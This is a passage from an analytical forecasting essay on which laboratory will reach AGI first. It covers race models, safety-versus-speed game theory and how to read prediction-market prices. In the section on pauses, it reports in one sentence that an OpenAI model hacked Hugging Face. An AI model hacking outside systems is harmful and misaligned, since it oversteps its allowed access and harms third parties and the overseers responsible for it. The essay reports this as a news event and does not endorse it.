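⅓ × 72% + ⅔ × 25% ≈ 41%.

Anthropic gets 23%, Google 19% and everyone else 17%. The one-third weight reflects a judgement that OpenAI's habit of regaining the lead deserves some credit, but that most of its past advantage could disappear before AGI arrives. Counting everyone else as a single candidate is also a judgement, and a fairly generous one for a group that has not set a record since GPT-4.

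### Computing power

Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, but the case of xAI suggests that having the most is not enough to win. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, while OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing power to train but scored three points lower. Epoch calls both estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

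A laboratory with much less computing power can still match the leaders' results later. In April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched that model's score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using about 15% of GPT-5's estimated training computation. Computing power therefore seems to help a laboratory reach a given level early, as long as its research is good enough to use it.

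This is mainly a reason to raise Google's probability. Google designs its own AI chips and owns its data centres, so it depends less than OpenAI or Anthropic on suppliers and outside money. That should matter more in a race lasting several years than it has in a contest decided every few weeks. An increase of three points seems about right, with one point taken from each of the others. A larger increase would be hard to defend, since Google has had these advantages throughout the period and led for only 39 days.

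### AI that speeds up AI research

A laboratory whose models do much of its research could pull away from the others. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to AI Forecast Ledger, though its research progress need not have risen by the same factor. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast.

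Even a factor of 1.9 could decide the race if only one laboratory had it. If two laboratories were level and each gaining 14 index points a year, and one began to progress 1.9 times as fast, it would be almost 13 points ahead after a year. That is a much bigger gap than any between the leading laboratories since 2024. In practice, faster research does not speed up everything, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

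OpenAI probably has a similar advantage. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement under the company's own safety rules, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The two companies measure different things, so we can't tell from these figures which is ahead. Anthropic also judged that its latest model had not crossed the company's threshold for concern about autonomy, a decision thezvi disputes.

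METR's figure is the better evidence because it comes from outside the company. It justifies about two extra points for Anthropic, which should come from Google and the smaller candidates. If one laboratory's speed-up reached three or four times while its rivals' stayed below two, the adjustment should be far larger.

### Models the public cannot see

Public scores lag behind the models that laboratories have privately. METR's estimate was for Anthropic's unreleased Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. OpenAI had a private model stronger than GPT-6 Astra within days of launching Astra, if its description of the Navier–Stokes system is accurate.

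Fable 5's public scores probably also understate what Anthropic had in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5's safety filters send some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests. Independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

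Anthropic and OpenAI both have hidden models, and Google may have one too, so hidden models make the estimate less certain without clearly favouring any company. If only Anthropic had one, its estimate should be several points higher. Hidden models also matter less when a question requires a public demonstration, although a laboratory with a strong private model can demonstrate it sooner than a rival that still has to train one.

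### Pauses and withdrawals

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its frontier development after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Engadget suggested GPT-6 Astra might be OpenAI's last major release for a while. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a little over two months after GPT-6 Astra. In October it stopped training its frontier models on the live internet, which could make it harder to teach them to work online.

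Governments can also interrupt a leader. The US government forced Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable three days after its release, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Epoch's index still shows Fable 5 in the lead from its release date, because it records when a model came out, not whether people could use it. The loss of access would matter more for a question that requires outsiders to test the system.

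A laboratory that pauses for a few weeks can lose the lead, since the median lead lasts seven weeks. Such a pause matters much less over four years, unless the same company has to pause repeatedly while others continue. OpenAI and Anthropic have each shown that they can lose time this way, so the probability for each should fall by about one percentage point, with one point going to Google and one to the other candidates as a group. A long pause at OpenAI alone would justify lowering its probability by five points or more.

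### China and the other challengers

Every model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which include the best-known Chinese models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

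The gap may be narrowing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, a score American laboratories had first passed in March. In Epoch's September data, it was slightly ahead of Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and further ahead of the best from xAI and Meta. In October, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on a rescaled version of its index, and GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53.

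Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise models for benchmarks and says there is some evidence of this among open-weight models, which is a reason to discount these scores. Following is also easier than leading, since a laboratory four months behind can see which approaches worked. To reach AGI first, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to take the lead, which they have not yet done.

Still, a four-month delay is short compared with the four years forecasters expect to wait. The Chinese results justify moving two points to "another organisation", one from OpenAI and one from Google. Within that group, perhaps seven points belong to Chinese laboratories, four to Musk's companies and two to Meta. The rest covers governments, university projects and companies that don't exist yet.

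### A provisional distribution

The table starts from the mixture of the record and an equal split, then applies the adjustments. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and are conditional on someone reaching AGI before the question's deadline.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 41 | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| Second index and recent results | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
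| Computing power | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| AI-assisted research | 0 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Unreleased models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pauses and withdrawals | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chinese laboratories | −1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| **Provisional estimate** | **35** | **26** | **21** | **18** |

The adjustments are rough, and another forecaster could reasonably double one or drop it. The weight on the past record affects the estimate more than any of them. OpenAI would be at 42% if the record had half the weight instead of a third, and at 28%, one point above Anthropic, if it had a fifth.

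## Turning the evidence into a model of the race

The provisional estimate is the same whether AGI arrives next year or in the 2040s, but it should differ because a two-month lead matters more in a short race than in a long one. A model of the race lets a forecaster calculate how much more it matters, and how far the estimate should move when a laboratory pauses or releases something unexpectedly good.

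### Constant arrival rates

In the simplest model, each laboratory has a fixed chance of reaching AGI in any given week, whatever the others do. Let λᵢ be laboratory i's rate per year, so that its chance of success in a very short time dt is λᵢdt, and let Λ be the sum of all the rates. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−Λt). For laboratory i to win at time t, everyone must have failed until then and i must succeed at that moment, which has probability e^(−Λt)λᵢdt. Adding this up over all possible times gives

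P(i is first) = λᵢ / Λ.

If the question has a deadline T years away, the chance that organisation i reaches AGI first and before the deadline is (λᵢ / Λ)(1 − e^(−ΛT)). Metaculus's median date for AGI is about four years away, which corresponds to a total rate Λ of about 17% a year. OpenAI's 35% share of that rate is about 6% a year, and its chance of reaching AGI first within four years is 17.5%.

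Economists have long used this model for patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the prize. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its rate once, at the start. More rivals make each firm spend less, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying. In Lee and Wilde's paper of the same name (1980), firms pay continuously until one wins, and more rivals make each firm spend more.

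AI laboratories pay for chips and staff year after year, so the second version fits them better. The disagreement matters more for when AGI arrives than for who builds it, because if every laboratory raises its rate by the same proportion, each one's share of the total stays the same.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, set out to fix a weakness in this model. Because the model's rates depend only on current spending, a laboratory with ten years of research behind it is no closer to AGI than a newcomer with the same budget. The winner's identity is also independent of when AGI arrives, so a leader's advantage never fades.

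### A common date and separate lags

Treating the laboratories as independent causes a bigger error. At the rates above, if OpenAI reached AGI first, the others would have a combined rate of about 11% a year, and the average wait for a second AGI would be almost nine years. Such a long wait is hard to believe when the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four months.

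The laboratories stay close because they use similar methods, hire one another's staff and buy chips from a few suppliers. A new training method soon spreads, and a chip shortage delays almost everyone. A better model therefore splits laboratory i's arrival date Tᵢ into a common date C, which covers everything that speeds up or slows down the whole field, and the laboratory's own lag Lᵢ:

Tᵢ = C + Lᵢ.

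Laboratory i beats laboratory j if C + Lᵢ < C + Lⱼ. The common date C cancels, leaving Lᵢ < Lⱼ, so a forecaster can have a good idea of who will build AGI first without any idea of when it will arrive.

Suppose Laboratory A is expected to reach AGI two months before Laboratory B, and each arrival date has a standard deviation of three years. If the dates are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 51 months, and A's chance of winning is 52%. If almost all the uncertainty is shared and the difference has a standard deviation of three months, A's chance is 75%.

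Some shocks are only partly shared. A shortage of Nvidia's chips would hurt OpenAI more than Google, which designs its own. A forecaster should put the shared part of such a delay into C and the rest into the lags.

### A lead that drifts

The lags also change over time. Suppose the leader is m months ahead of its only rival, and that luck changes the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of s√t months after t years. The square root appears because good and bad luck partly cancel, so four years of luck move the gap only twice as far as one year does. The gap at time t is then m + s√t × Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the leader is still ahead if this is above zero. The probability is

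Φ(m / (s√t)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. With a lead of two months and s = 3, the leader is still ahead with a probability of 91% after three months, 75% after one year and 63% after four.

In *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) studied more than 40,000 games in four sports and found that this kind of random walk also describes the lead in a game well, especially in basketball. They estimated that luck and differences in ability have comparable effects on the final margin of a typical basketball game.

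The original leader is much more likely to be ahead after four years than to stay ahead throughout. Once the gap has closed to zero, the two laboratories are equally likely to be in front at the end. The chance that the gap closes at some point is therefore twice the 37% chance that the original leader finishes behind, or 74%. Because the leader has only a 26% chance of never losing its lead, a forecaster should not rule it out the first time a rival overtakes it.

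The sports research also gives a reason to discount OpenAI's record of leading on 73% of days. Under the arcsine law that Clauset and colleagues tested, one of two equally good competitors will lead for at least 73% of the time in about 70% of races, so a lead that long is common even when neither is better. The comparison is rough because the AI race has more than two competitors, but it supports giving the record only a third of the weight in the first estimate.

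A value of about three for s fits the same record fairly well. With s = 3, a leader one month ahead of two equal rivals should be in front 53% of the time after six months and 47% after a year. On Epoch AI's index, the actual figures were 56% and 47%. Other combinations of m and s would fit about as well.

### How the arrival date changes the odds

Nobody knows t, so a forecaster has to average over possible arrival dates:

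P(laboratory is first) = Σ P(date) × P(laboratory leads at that date).

In an invented example, one forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in one year, 40% in four years and 20% in nine. Another gives those dates 10%, 30% and 60%. With a two-month lead, the leader has a 75% chance of being first if AGI arrives in one year, 63% if it arrives in four and 59% if it arrives in nine. The first forecaster should therefore give the leader 0.4 × 75% + 0.4 × 63% + 0.2 × 59%, or 67%, and the second should give it 62%. Shorter timelines favour today's leader, but the difference is modest when there is only one rival.

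The sum assumes that the date and the gap are unrelated, which is not quite right. A laboratory that makes a breakthrough moves ahead of its rivals and also brings AGI closer. An early arrival would therefore suggest that one laboratory had moved well ahead of the others, possibly not today's leader. Conditional markets on timing could help measure this effect if they had enough traders.

### Simulating several laboratories

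With more than two laboratories there is no simple formula, but a short computer program can do the work:

1. Write down how many months each laboratory is behind the leader, and how uncertain each figure is.
2. Draw a possible true position for each laboratory from that range.
3. Draw an arrival date from a forecast of when AGI will come.
4. For every month until that date, move each laboratory forwards or backwards by a random amount. To match s = 3, the standard deviation should be about 0.6 months.
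5. Record which laboratory is ahead on the arrival date.
6. Repeat this 10,000 times. A laboratory's probability is the share of runs that it wins.

With that many runs, the random error on a probability of 35% is about half a percentage point. The table shows the results for four invented laboratories, where A is exactly two months ahead of B, four ahead of C and six ahead of D.

| AGI arrives after | A | B | C | D |
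|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 91% | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |
| One year | 71% | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| Four years | 51% | 28% | 14% | 7% |
| Nine years | 42% | 28% | 18% | 11% |

The arrival date matters more here than it did with two laboratories. The forecaster with short timelines in the earlier example should give A 57%, and the one with long timelines should give it 48%. Long timelines mainly help the outsiders. B hardly gains from a longer race, because it loses about as much probability to C and D as it takes from A.

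The model can also run backwards, from an estimate to the leads that would produce it, to check whether the estimate is plausible. The simulation gives roughly the provisional estimate for a four-year race if OpenAI is one month ahead of Anthropic and about two months ahead of both Google and the best of everyone else. The lead over Anthropic is plausible. The lead over everyone else looks too small for any single Chinese laboratory, but that group contains many candidates, and it wins if any one of them gets lucky.

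### Leads that grow or shrink

The model so far assumes that only luck changes the gap. But a lead could also grow if the best model helps its owner build the next one faster. Suppose the lead tends to grow at a rate of k a year, in addition to the random changes. The √t in the formula then becomes √((1 − e^(−2kt)) / 2k). If a lead tends to double every year, k is 0.69, and a two-month lead gives an 82% chance of being ahead after one year and 78% after four. After that, the probability barely falls, because whichever organisation is ahead usually has too large a lead for later luck to reverse. If a lead tends to halve every year instead, k is −0.69, and the probabilities are 67% after one year and 52% after four.

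Economic theory allows for followers either to catch up or to fall further behind. In many models of races with several stages, the firm that falls behind invests less and drops further back. But Doraszelski found that when knowledge builds up gradually, a firm eases off as its knowledge grows, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. His examples include the Human Genome Project, which brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it. The frequent changes of leader since 2024 look more like catching up than pulling away.

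Research automation could change that. In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year because it had the best feedback loop between AI and research. The forecasting company had ranked Anthropic last of five laboratories on both data and computing power. Anthropic topped Artificial Analysis's index in late October, but that is weak evidence for the feedback loop.

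OpenAI is automating quickly too. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If automation speeds up every leading laboratory equally, its effect belongs in the common date and does not change who wins. A forecaster should use a positive k only if the best model gives its owner an advantage that rivals can't soon copy.

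### Speed and caution

A laboratory can also gain time by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

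Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the level of safety. The cost of the cut is an extra risk ε of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

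safety = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With four teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, every team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Since every team cuts safety by the same amount, none gains an advantage, and the most capable team wins, as it would have if everyone had been careful. Armstrong and colleagues found that it also wins when each team knows only its own capability, and when all the capabilities are public. In the last case, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is, so a close race makes even the leader careless. If all the labs relax their safety standards, people should therefore worry more but not change their odds on which lab will be first.

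This result depends on the teams having the same attitude to winning. Suppose Laboratory A has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while Laboratory B has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.3. B wins by 0.3 to 0.2 despite being less capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But when forecasting which laboratory will be first, carelessness matters only in those close enough to the lead for it to help them win.

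How far behind a careless laboratory can start and still win depends on how long the race lasts. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that developers who ignore safety work faster by a constant factor, so their advantage grows over time. If a careless laboratory works 10% faster, it saves about one month on work that would take a careful one a year, and more than four months on work that would take four years. A two-month lead would therefore be enough for the careful laboratory to win only the shorter race.

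Laboratories that are behind may be the most tempted to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Fear of falling behind, early habits and the opponent's choices helped to explain the risky choices, which did not depend on appetite for risk alone. If laboratories behave similarly, leads will tend to shrink, and k should be lower. The adjustment should be small, because the participants had much less to lose than a company facing regulators and lawsuits.

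### Pauses, secrecy, mergers and governments

If one laboratory pauses alone, its lead shrinks by the full length of the pause. For a leader two months ahead, pausing for a month reduces its chance of being first from 91% to 75% if AGI is three months away, but only from 63% to 57% if AGI is four years away. If every laboratory joins the pause, AGI arrives later but their order doesn't change.

Joint pauses are possible but fragile. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research carries a growing risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Once the risk is high enough in the model, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other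 does.

In this model, both firms stop by a definite point if each immediately sees the other stop, but they may both carry on until disaster if the news takes too long. When each thinks the other may be reckless enough never to stop, low trust guarantees that both carry on until disaster. Stopping is permanent in the model, whereas the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. Still, the model suggests that forecasters should treat pauses as linked when the laboratories can monitor and trust one another, and as separate setbacks otherwise.

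Secrecy about unreleased models makes the current lead uncertain, which matters a great deal when AGI seems close but hardly at all when it seems far away. If the estimate of the lead has a standard deviation of u months, the leader's chance of winning becomes Φ(m / √(u² + s²t)). With m = 2 and s = 3, raising u from 0 to 2 lowers that chance from 91% to 79% in a three-month race, but only from 63% to 62% in a four-year one.

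A merger can reduce the partners' combined chance of winning. In the four-year race between A, B, C and D, laboratories B and C have a combined chance of about 43%. If they merged and continued only B's programme, they would have 33%, because they would have one chance to get lucky instead of two. The merger would raise their chance only if their combined staff and chips made the new laboratory considerably faster.

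A government takeover mainly changes who gets the credit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the US government would take over OpenAI in a race OpenAI would otherwise win. If the rules credit the government, OpenAI's chance of winning falls from 35% to 31.5%. The deduction should be larger for laboratories near the front, since a government has little reason to seize one that is far behind.

### The assumptions that matter most

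The baseline for the table assumes a two-month lead over one rival, s = 3 and AGI in four years, which gives the leader a 63% chance of reaching AGI first. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Less favourable to the leader | More favourable to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Steady difference in speed | 37% if the rival gains a month a year | 84% if the leader gains a month a year |
| Whether leads feed on themselves | 52% if they halve every year | 78% if they double every year |
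| Size of the current lead | 57% if one month | 75% if four months |
| Size of random changes | 57% if s = 6 | 75% if s = 1.5 |
| Arrival date | 59% if in nine years | 75% if in one year |
| Knowledge of the current lead | 62% if u = 2 | 63% if the lead is known exactly |

A steady difference in speed matters most, even though a laboratory that gains a month a year on its rival is working only about 8% faster. A forecaster can include this difference by adding v months to the lead for each year of the race, which makes the formula Φ((m + vt) / (s√t)). Over four years, knowing which laboratory is improving fastest is therefore more useful than knowing which has the best model today.

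Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Fast growth is easier from a low base, and more computing power does not guarantee faster research, as xAI found with Grok 4. But if the faster growth in spending let Anthropic gain even one month a year on OpenAI, Anthropic would become the favourite in the provisional estimate.

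### Updating on a new model

Suppose Google releases a model that puts it a month ahead of everyone else, when most forecasters expected it to stay behind. In an illustration with invented numbers, Google wins 2,100 of 10,000 simulated races, matching the provisional estimate. A release like this happens in 630 of the races Google wins (30%) and in 1,580 of the 7,900 it loses (20%).

A forecaster who has seen the release can discard every race without one. Google wins 630 of the remaining 2,210, so its probability rises from 21% to 28.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The release is 1.5 times as likely if Google is going to win, so Google's odds rise from 21:79 to 31.5:79. If the release is equally likely whichever of the other candidates wins, their probabilities stay in the same proportions, which leaves OpenAI with 31.7%, Anthropic with 23.5% and everyone else with 16.3%.

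The ratio of 1.5 should reflect everything known about the model. Five benchmarks that all show Google in front are mostly measuring the same improvement, so multiplying by 1.5 for each would overstate the evidence. If the forecaster's estimate already allowed for the release, Google's probability should stay at 21%.

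## Reading a market price as a probability

The estimates so far have not used market prices. Before comparing them with a price, a forecaster has to check that the price is current, allow for the years traders wait to be paid, and consider who is trading and why. Taking the wrong number from the screen is the simplest mistake, and on AGI contracts it is often one of the largest.

### Bids, asks and last trades

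An exchange has at least three prices for the same contract. The ask is the lowest price at which someone will sell Yes, the bid is the highest price at which someone will buy it, and the last trade could have been at either. Kalshi shows the prices for buying Yes and buying No, so the bid for Yes is a dollar minus the price of No.

In early 2026, Octagon AI listed Kalshi's contract on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 at 48 cents for Yes and 57 cents for No. Buying No at 57 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 43 cents, so the bid for Yes was 43 cents and the midpoint was 45.5 cents. Octagon AI gave the "implied probability" as 48%, which is the ask. The midpoint is a better default because it favours neither buyers nor sellers.

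The percentage on Kalshi's site is the last traded price. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a contract on US inflation on 7 May 2025. The site displayed 28%, but buying Yes cost 32 cents, and the midpoint between the bid and ask was 30 cents. Only $33.60 of Yes was available at 32 cents, compared with $3,336 at 33 cents, so a forecaster should check the price at which a substantial sum could trade, not just the best quote.

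Prices from old trades can imply probabilities that contradict each other. On 28 March 2026, PredictMarketCap showed a 51% chance on Kalshi that some company would announce AGI before April 2028, but a 48% chance of an announcement before July 2028. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because any announcement before April is also before July. The most likely explanation is that the two contracts last traded at different times, or that one traded at its ask and the other at its bid.

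In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030 had about $1,400 of open interest (money tied up in outstanding bets) and an 8-cent spread between bid and ask. With so little money involved, a forecaster should record the date and the full range from bid to ask. Quotes can also go stale, because traders sometimes leave old offers in place after the news changes.

### Making several prices add up

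The prices of rival outcomes should add up to a dollar, but they do not always do so. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed seven ranges. The ask prices added up to 111.5 cents, and the midpoints between bid and ask added up to 99.3 cents.

Dividing each ask by the total of the asks would have understated the probability of the favourite, a valuation of $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. Its ask of 68.3 cents comes to 61% after division, but traders were offering to buy it at 62.7 cents. This happens because spreads are relatively wider on unlikely outcomes, such as the $2.00 to $2.25 trillion range, which had a bid of 3.2 cents and an ask of 11.1 cents.

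If the midpoints still add up to more than a dollar, there are several ways to remove the excess. The table applies three of them to five laboratories' invented prices, which total 110 cents.

| Laboratory | Price | Divide by the total | Subtract equally | Raise to a power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36.4% | 38% | 37.4% |
| B | 30 | 27.3% | 28% | 27.5% |
| C | 25 | 22.7% | 23% | 22.6% |
| D | 10 | 9.1% | 8% | 8.5% |
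| E | 5 | 4.5% | 3% | 4.0% |

Proportional rescaling, in the third column, assumes that every price is too high by the same percentage. The other two methods assume that long shots are the most overpriced. Equal subtraction takes two points from each laboratory, which would make a one-cent candidate's probability negative. The power method raises each price, as a fraction of a dollar, to the same power, here about 1.07, chosen so that the results add up to one. It never produces a negative number, so it is safer than equal subtraction when a list includes many long shots.

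No method of rescaling prices to 100% suits contracts that can pay out together, such as announcement markets on different companies, or "before 2028" and "before 2030" contracts on the same company. Rescaling a list that has no "other" option assumes that nobody outside the list can win.

### The cost of waiting

For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could buy No on "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" for about 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance that he would return. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, offer another explanation. Buying No at that price would earn about 4.2%, but it would lock up the money for most of a year. Paying much more than 96 cents would make little sense if the money could earn a similar return elsewhere.

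The part of the gap between price and probability that comes from locked-up money is the settlement discount. Gebele and Matthes write

price = probability × D(τ),

where τ is the time until the winners can collect and D(τ) is what traders will pay today for a certain dollar at that time. D also allows for other drawbacks of waiting, such as the risk that the platform fails.

A price of 96 cents could reflect doubt about the outcome, delay before settlement, or both. Gebele and Matthes started with all 323,342 markets listed on Polymarket up to the end of 2025. They kept those that lasted at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days running, and removed any that later reversed sharply. For their main estimates, they also left out markets with a feature that releases locked-up money early. They then estimated D(τ) at each time to settlement from the highest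 prices, where the least doubt should remain.

If τ is in days, the yearly return that traders require is

(1 / D)^(365/τ) − 1.

The average required return was 3.06%, 4.36% or 6.89% a year, depending on how closely the curve followed the highest prices. The required return also varied with the time left until settlement. It was high in the last few days, when even a tenth of a cent amounts to a large annual rate. It levelled off at about 20 days before settlement and peaked again at around 230 to 260 days.

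Without any correction, near-certain contracts were underpriced by about 1.7 cents more for each extra 100 days they had to run. Dividing the prices by D reduced that slope by 48% with the lowest curve and 88% with the highest. When Gebele and Matthes estimated the curves on one set of events and applied them to another, the slope fell by 56% to 93%.

The 88% is probably too high, because any remaining uncertainty in the prices makes the discount look larger than it is. The correction also improved overall accuracy only slightly, reducing the Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts) by just 0.6% even for contracts with more than 180 days to run. It matters most for prices close to zero or a dollar.

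### What the discount does to an unlikely event

Yes and No together pay exactly a dollar, so a discount on No raises the price of Yes. If the event has probability q and buyers of No require the full discount, the price of Yes is

1 − (1 − q)D = q + (1 − q)(1 − D).

Suppose a small laboratory has a 5% chance of announcing AGI before 2030 and the contract has three years to run. At a required return of 4.36% a year, D is 1/1.0436³, or about 0.88. No is worth 0.95 × 0.88 = 83.6 cents, and Yes costs 16.4 cents, more than three times its probability. On the lowest and highest curves, Yes costs 13 and 22 cents.

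Interest on the locked-up money removes most of this effect. Kalshi was paying 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, according to a copy of its help page from 4 December 2026. Traders who require 4.36% a year therefore need less than 1% from the contract itself, so D rises to about 0.976 and Yes costs 7.3 cents. A forecaster can recover the probability by dividing the price of No by D and subtracting the result from one.

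Kalshi pays a variable rate, which was 4.05% when it announced the scheme in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. The scheme is limited to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4% on selected long-running markets, so a forecaster should check whether a given contract is included.

The example assumes that the yearly rate holds for three years, which goes beyond the evidence. Maresca (2026) points out in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that an earlier model predicts errors of more than 30 percentage points when extended to two years, which seems implausible. Gebele and Matthes report that paying interest removed roughly 83% of the long-horizon distortion in Maresca's simulated market. They also found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, although the two platforms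 differ in more than interest.

When a contract trades near 50 cents, buyers of Yes and No tie up similar amounts of money, so their discounts largely cancel. The OpenAI contract has a midpoint of 45.5 cents and four years to run. With interest at 3.50%, applying the whole discount to No gives a probability of 44%, and applying it all to Yes gives 47%. Both figures fall between the bid and the ask, so the correction is hardly worth making. The timing of payment makes No slightly less attractive, because Yes can pay soon after an announcement but No cannot pay until the deadline.

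On a real-money exchange, a single question about which lab will be first would probably have a smaller discount than a set of separate contracts. In an example from Kalshi's *Collateral return*, a trader buys No on two rival candidates for $1.30. Because at least one candidate must lose, Kalshi releases $1 and locks up only 30 cents. Polymarket can convert a set of No contracts in a similar way. With five candidates, a discount of 4 cents on a near-certain No would shrink to about 1 cent.

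Without such a scheme, the discount can explain why several candidates' prices add up to more than a dollar. With D at 0.975, five candidates' prices would total 110 cents, as in the invented table. Each price would include the same 2.5 cents from the discount, so subtracting an equal amount from each would come closest to the true probabilities.

### Overpriced long shots

Long shots are often overpriced even shortly before a market closes. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average, while those who paid over 50 cents made a small profit. The losses are large because a small error in cents is a large share of a low price. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average.

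The average return was −31% for traders who accepted someone else's offer and −10% for those who posted an offer and waited. Fees explain only part of the losses. During this period, Kalshi charged traders who accepted offers 7 cents × P(1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars, so the fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent. The fee was the same for Yes and No. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* finds that equal fees on both sides need not move the price away from the probability, though a fee on winnings generally does.

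Bürgi and colleagues' regression gives a rough correction, with the price in cents:

probability in % ≈ 1.034 × price − 1.7.

The formula converts a 5-cent price to a probability of 3.4%. Octagon AI's quotes for OpenAI achieving AGI before 2027 had a midpoint of 15.5 cents, which converts to 14.3%. The 2030 midpoint of 45.5 cents barely changes. Below about 2 cents the formula gives a negative number, so a forecaster should use a small positive probability instead.

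The evidence from Polymarket is mixed. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, although the margin of error includes zero loss. When every contract counted equally, they lost 6.3 cents per dollar. Grouping related contracts into events and weighting each event equally turned the loss into a gain of 4.1 cents. The bias was consistent in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports, and in technology it depended on the weighting.

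The losses were no smaller in events that let traders share collateral between outcomes, which suggests that locked-up money is not the main reason people overpay for long shots. Part of the reason may be that traders like betting on Yes. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle as No.

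Applying both corrections to a Kalshi price does not count the same error twice, because Bürgi and colleagues measured the bias shortly before the contracts settled. The Polymarket figures cover contracts of all lengths, so they may already include some settlement discount. Too few AGI contracts have settled to measure either effect on them directly. A reasonable adjustment is to subtract one or two points from AGI contracts priced between 5 and 20 cents and leave those near 50 cents unchanged.

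### Whether a price is an average belief

The economist Charles Manski argued in 2006 that a price can be far from what traders believe on average. In his model, everyone has the same budget and stakes all of it on whichever side looks better. Since each Yes is matched with a No, a price of 30 cents means 30% of the money is on Yes and 70% on No.

A price of 30% shows only that 30% of traders think the probability is above 30%. They might think it is barely above 30% while everyone else thinks it is zero, for an average of 0.3 × 30%, or 9%. Or they might be certain of the event while everyone else thinks the probability is just under 30%, for an average of 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 30%, or 51%. In general, at a price p the average belief can be anywhere from p² to 2p − p².

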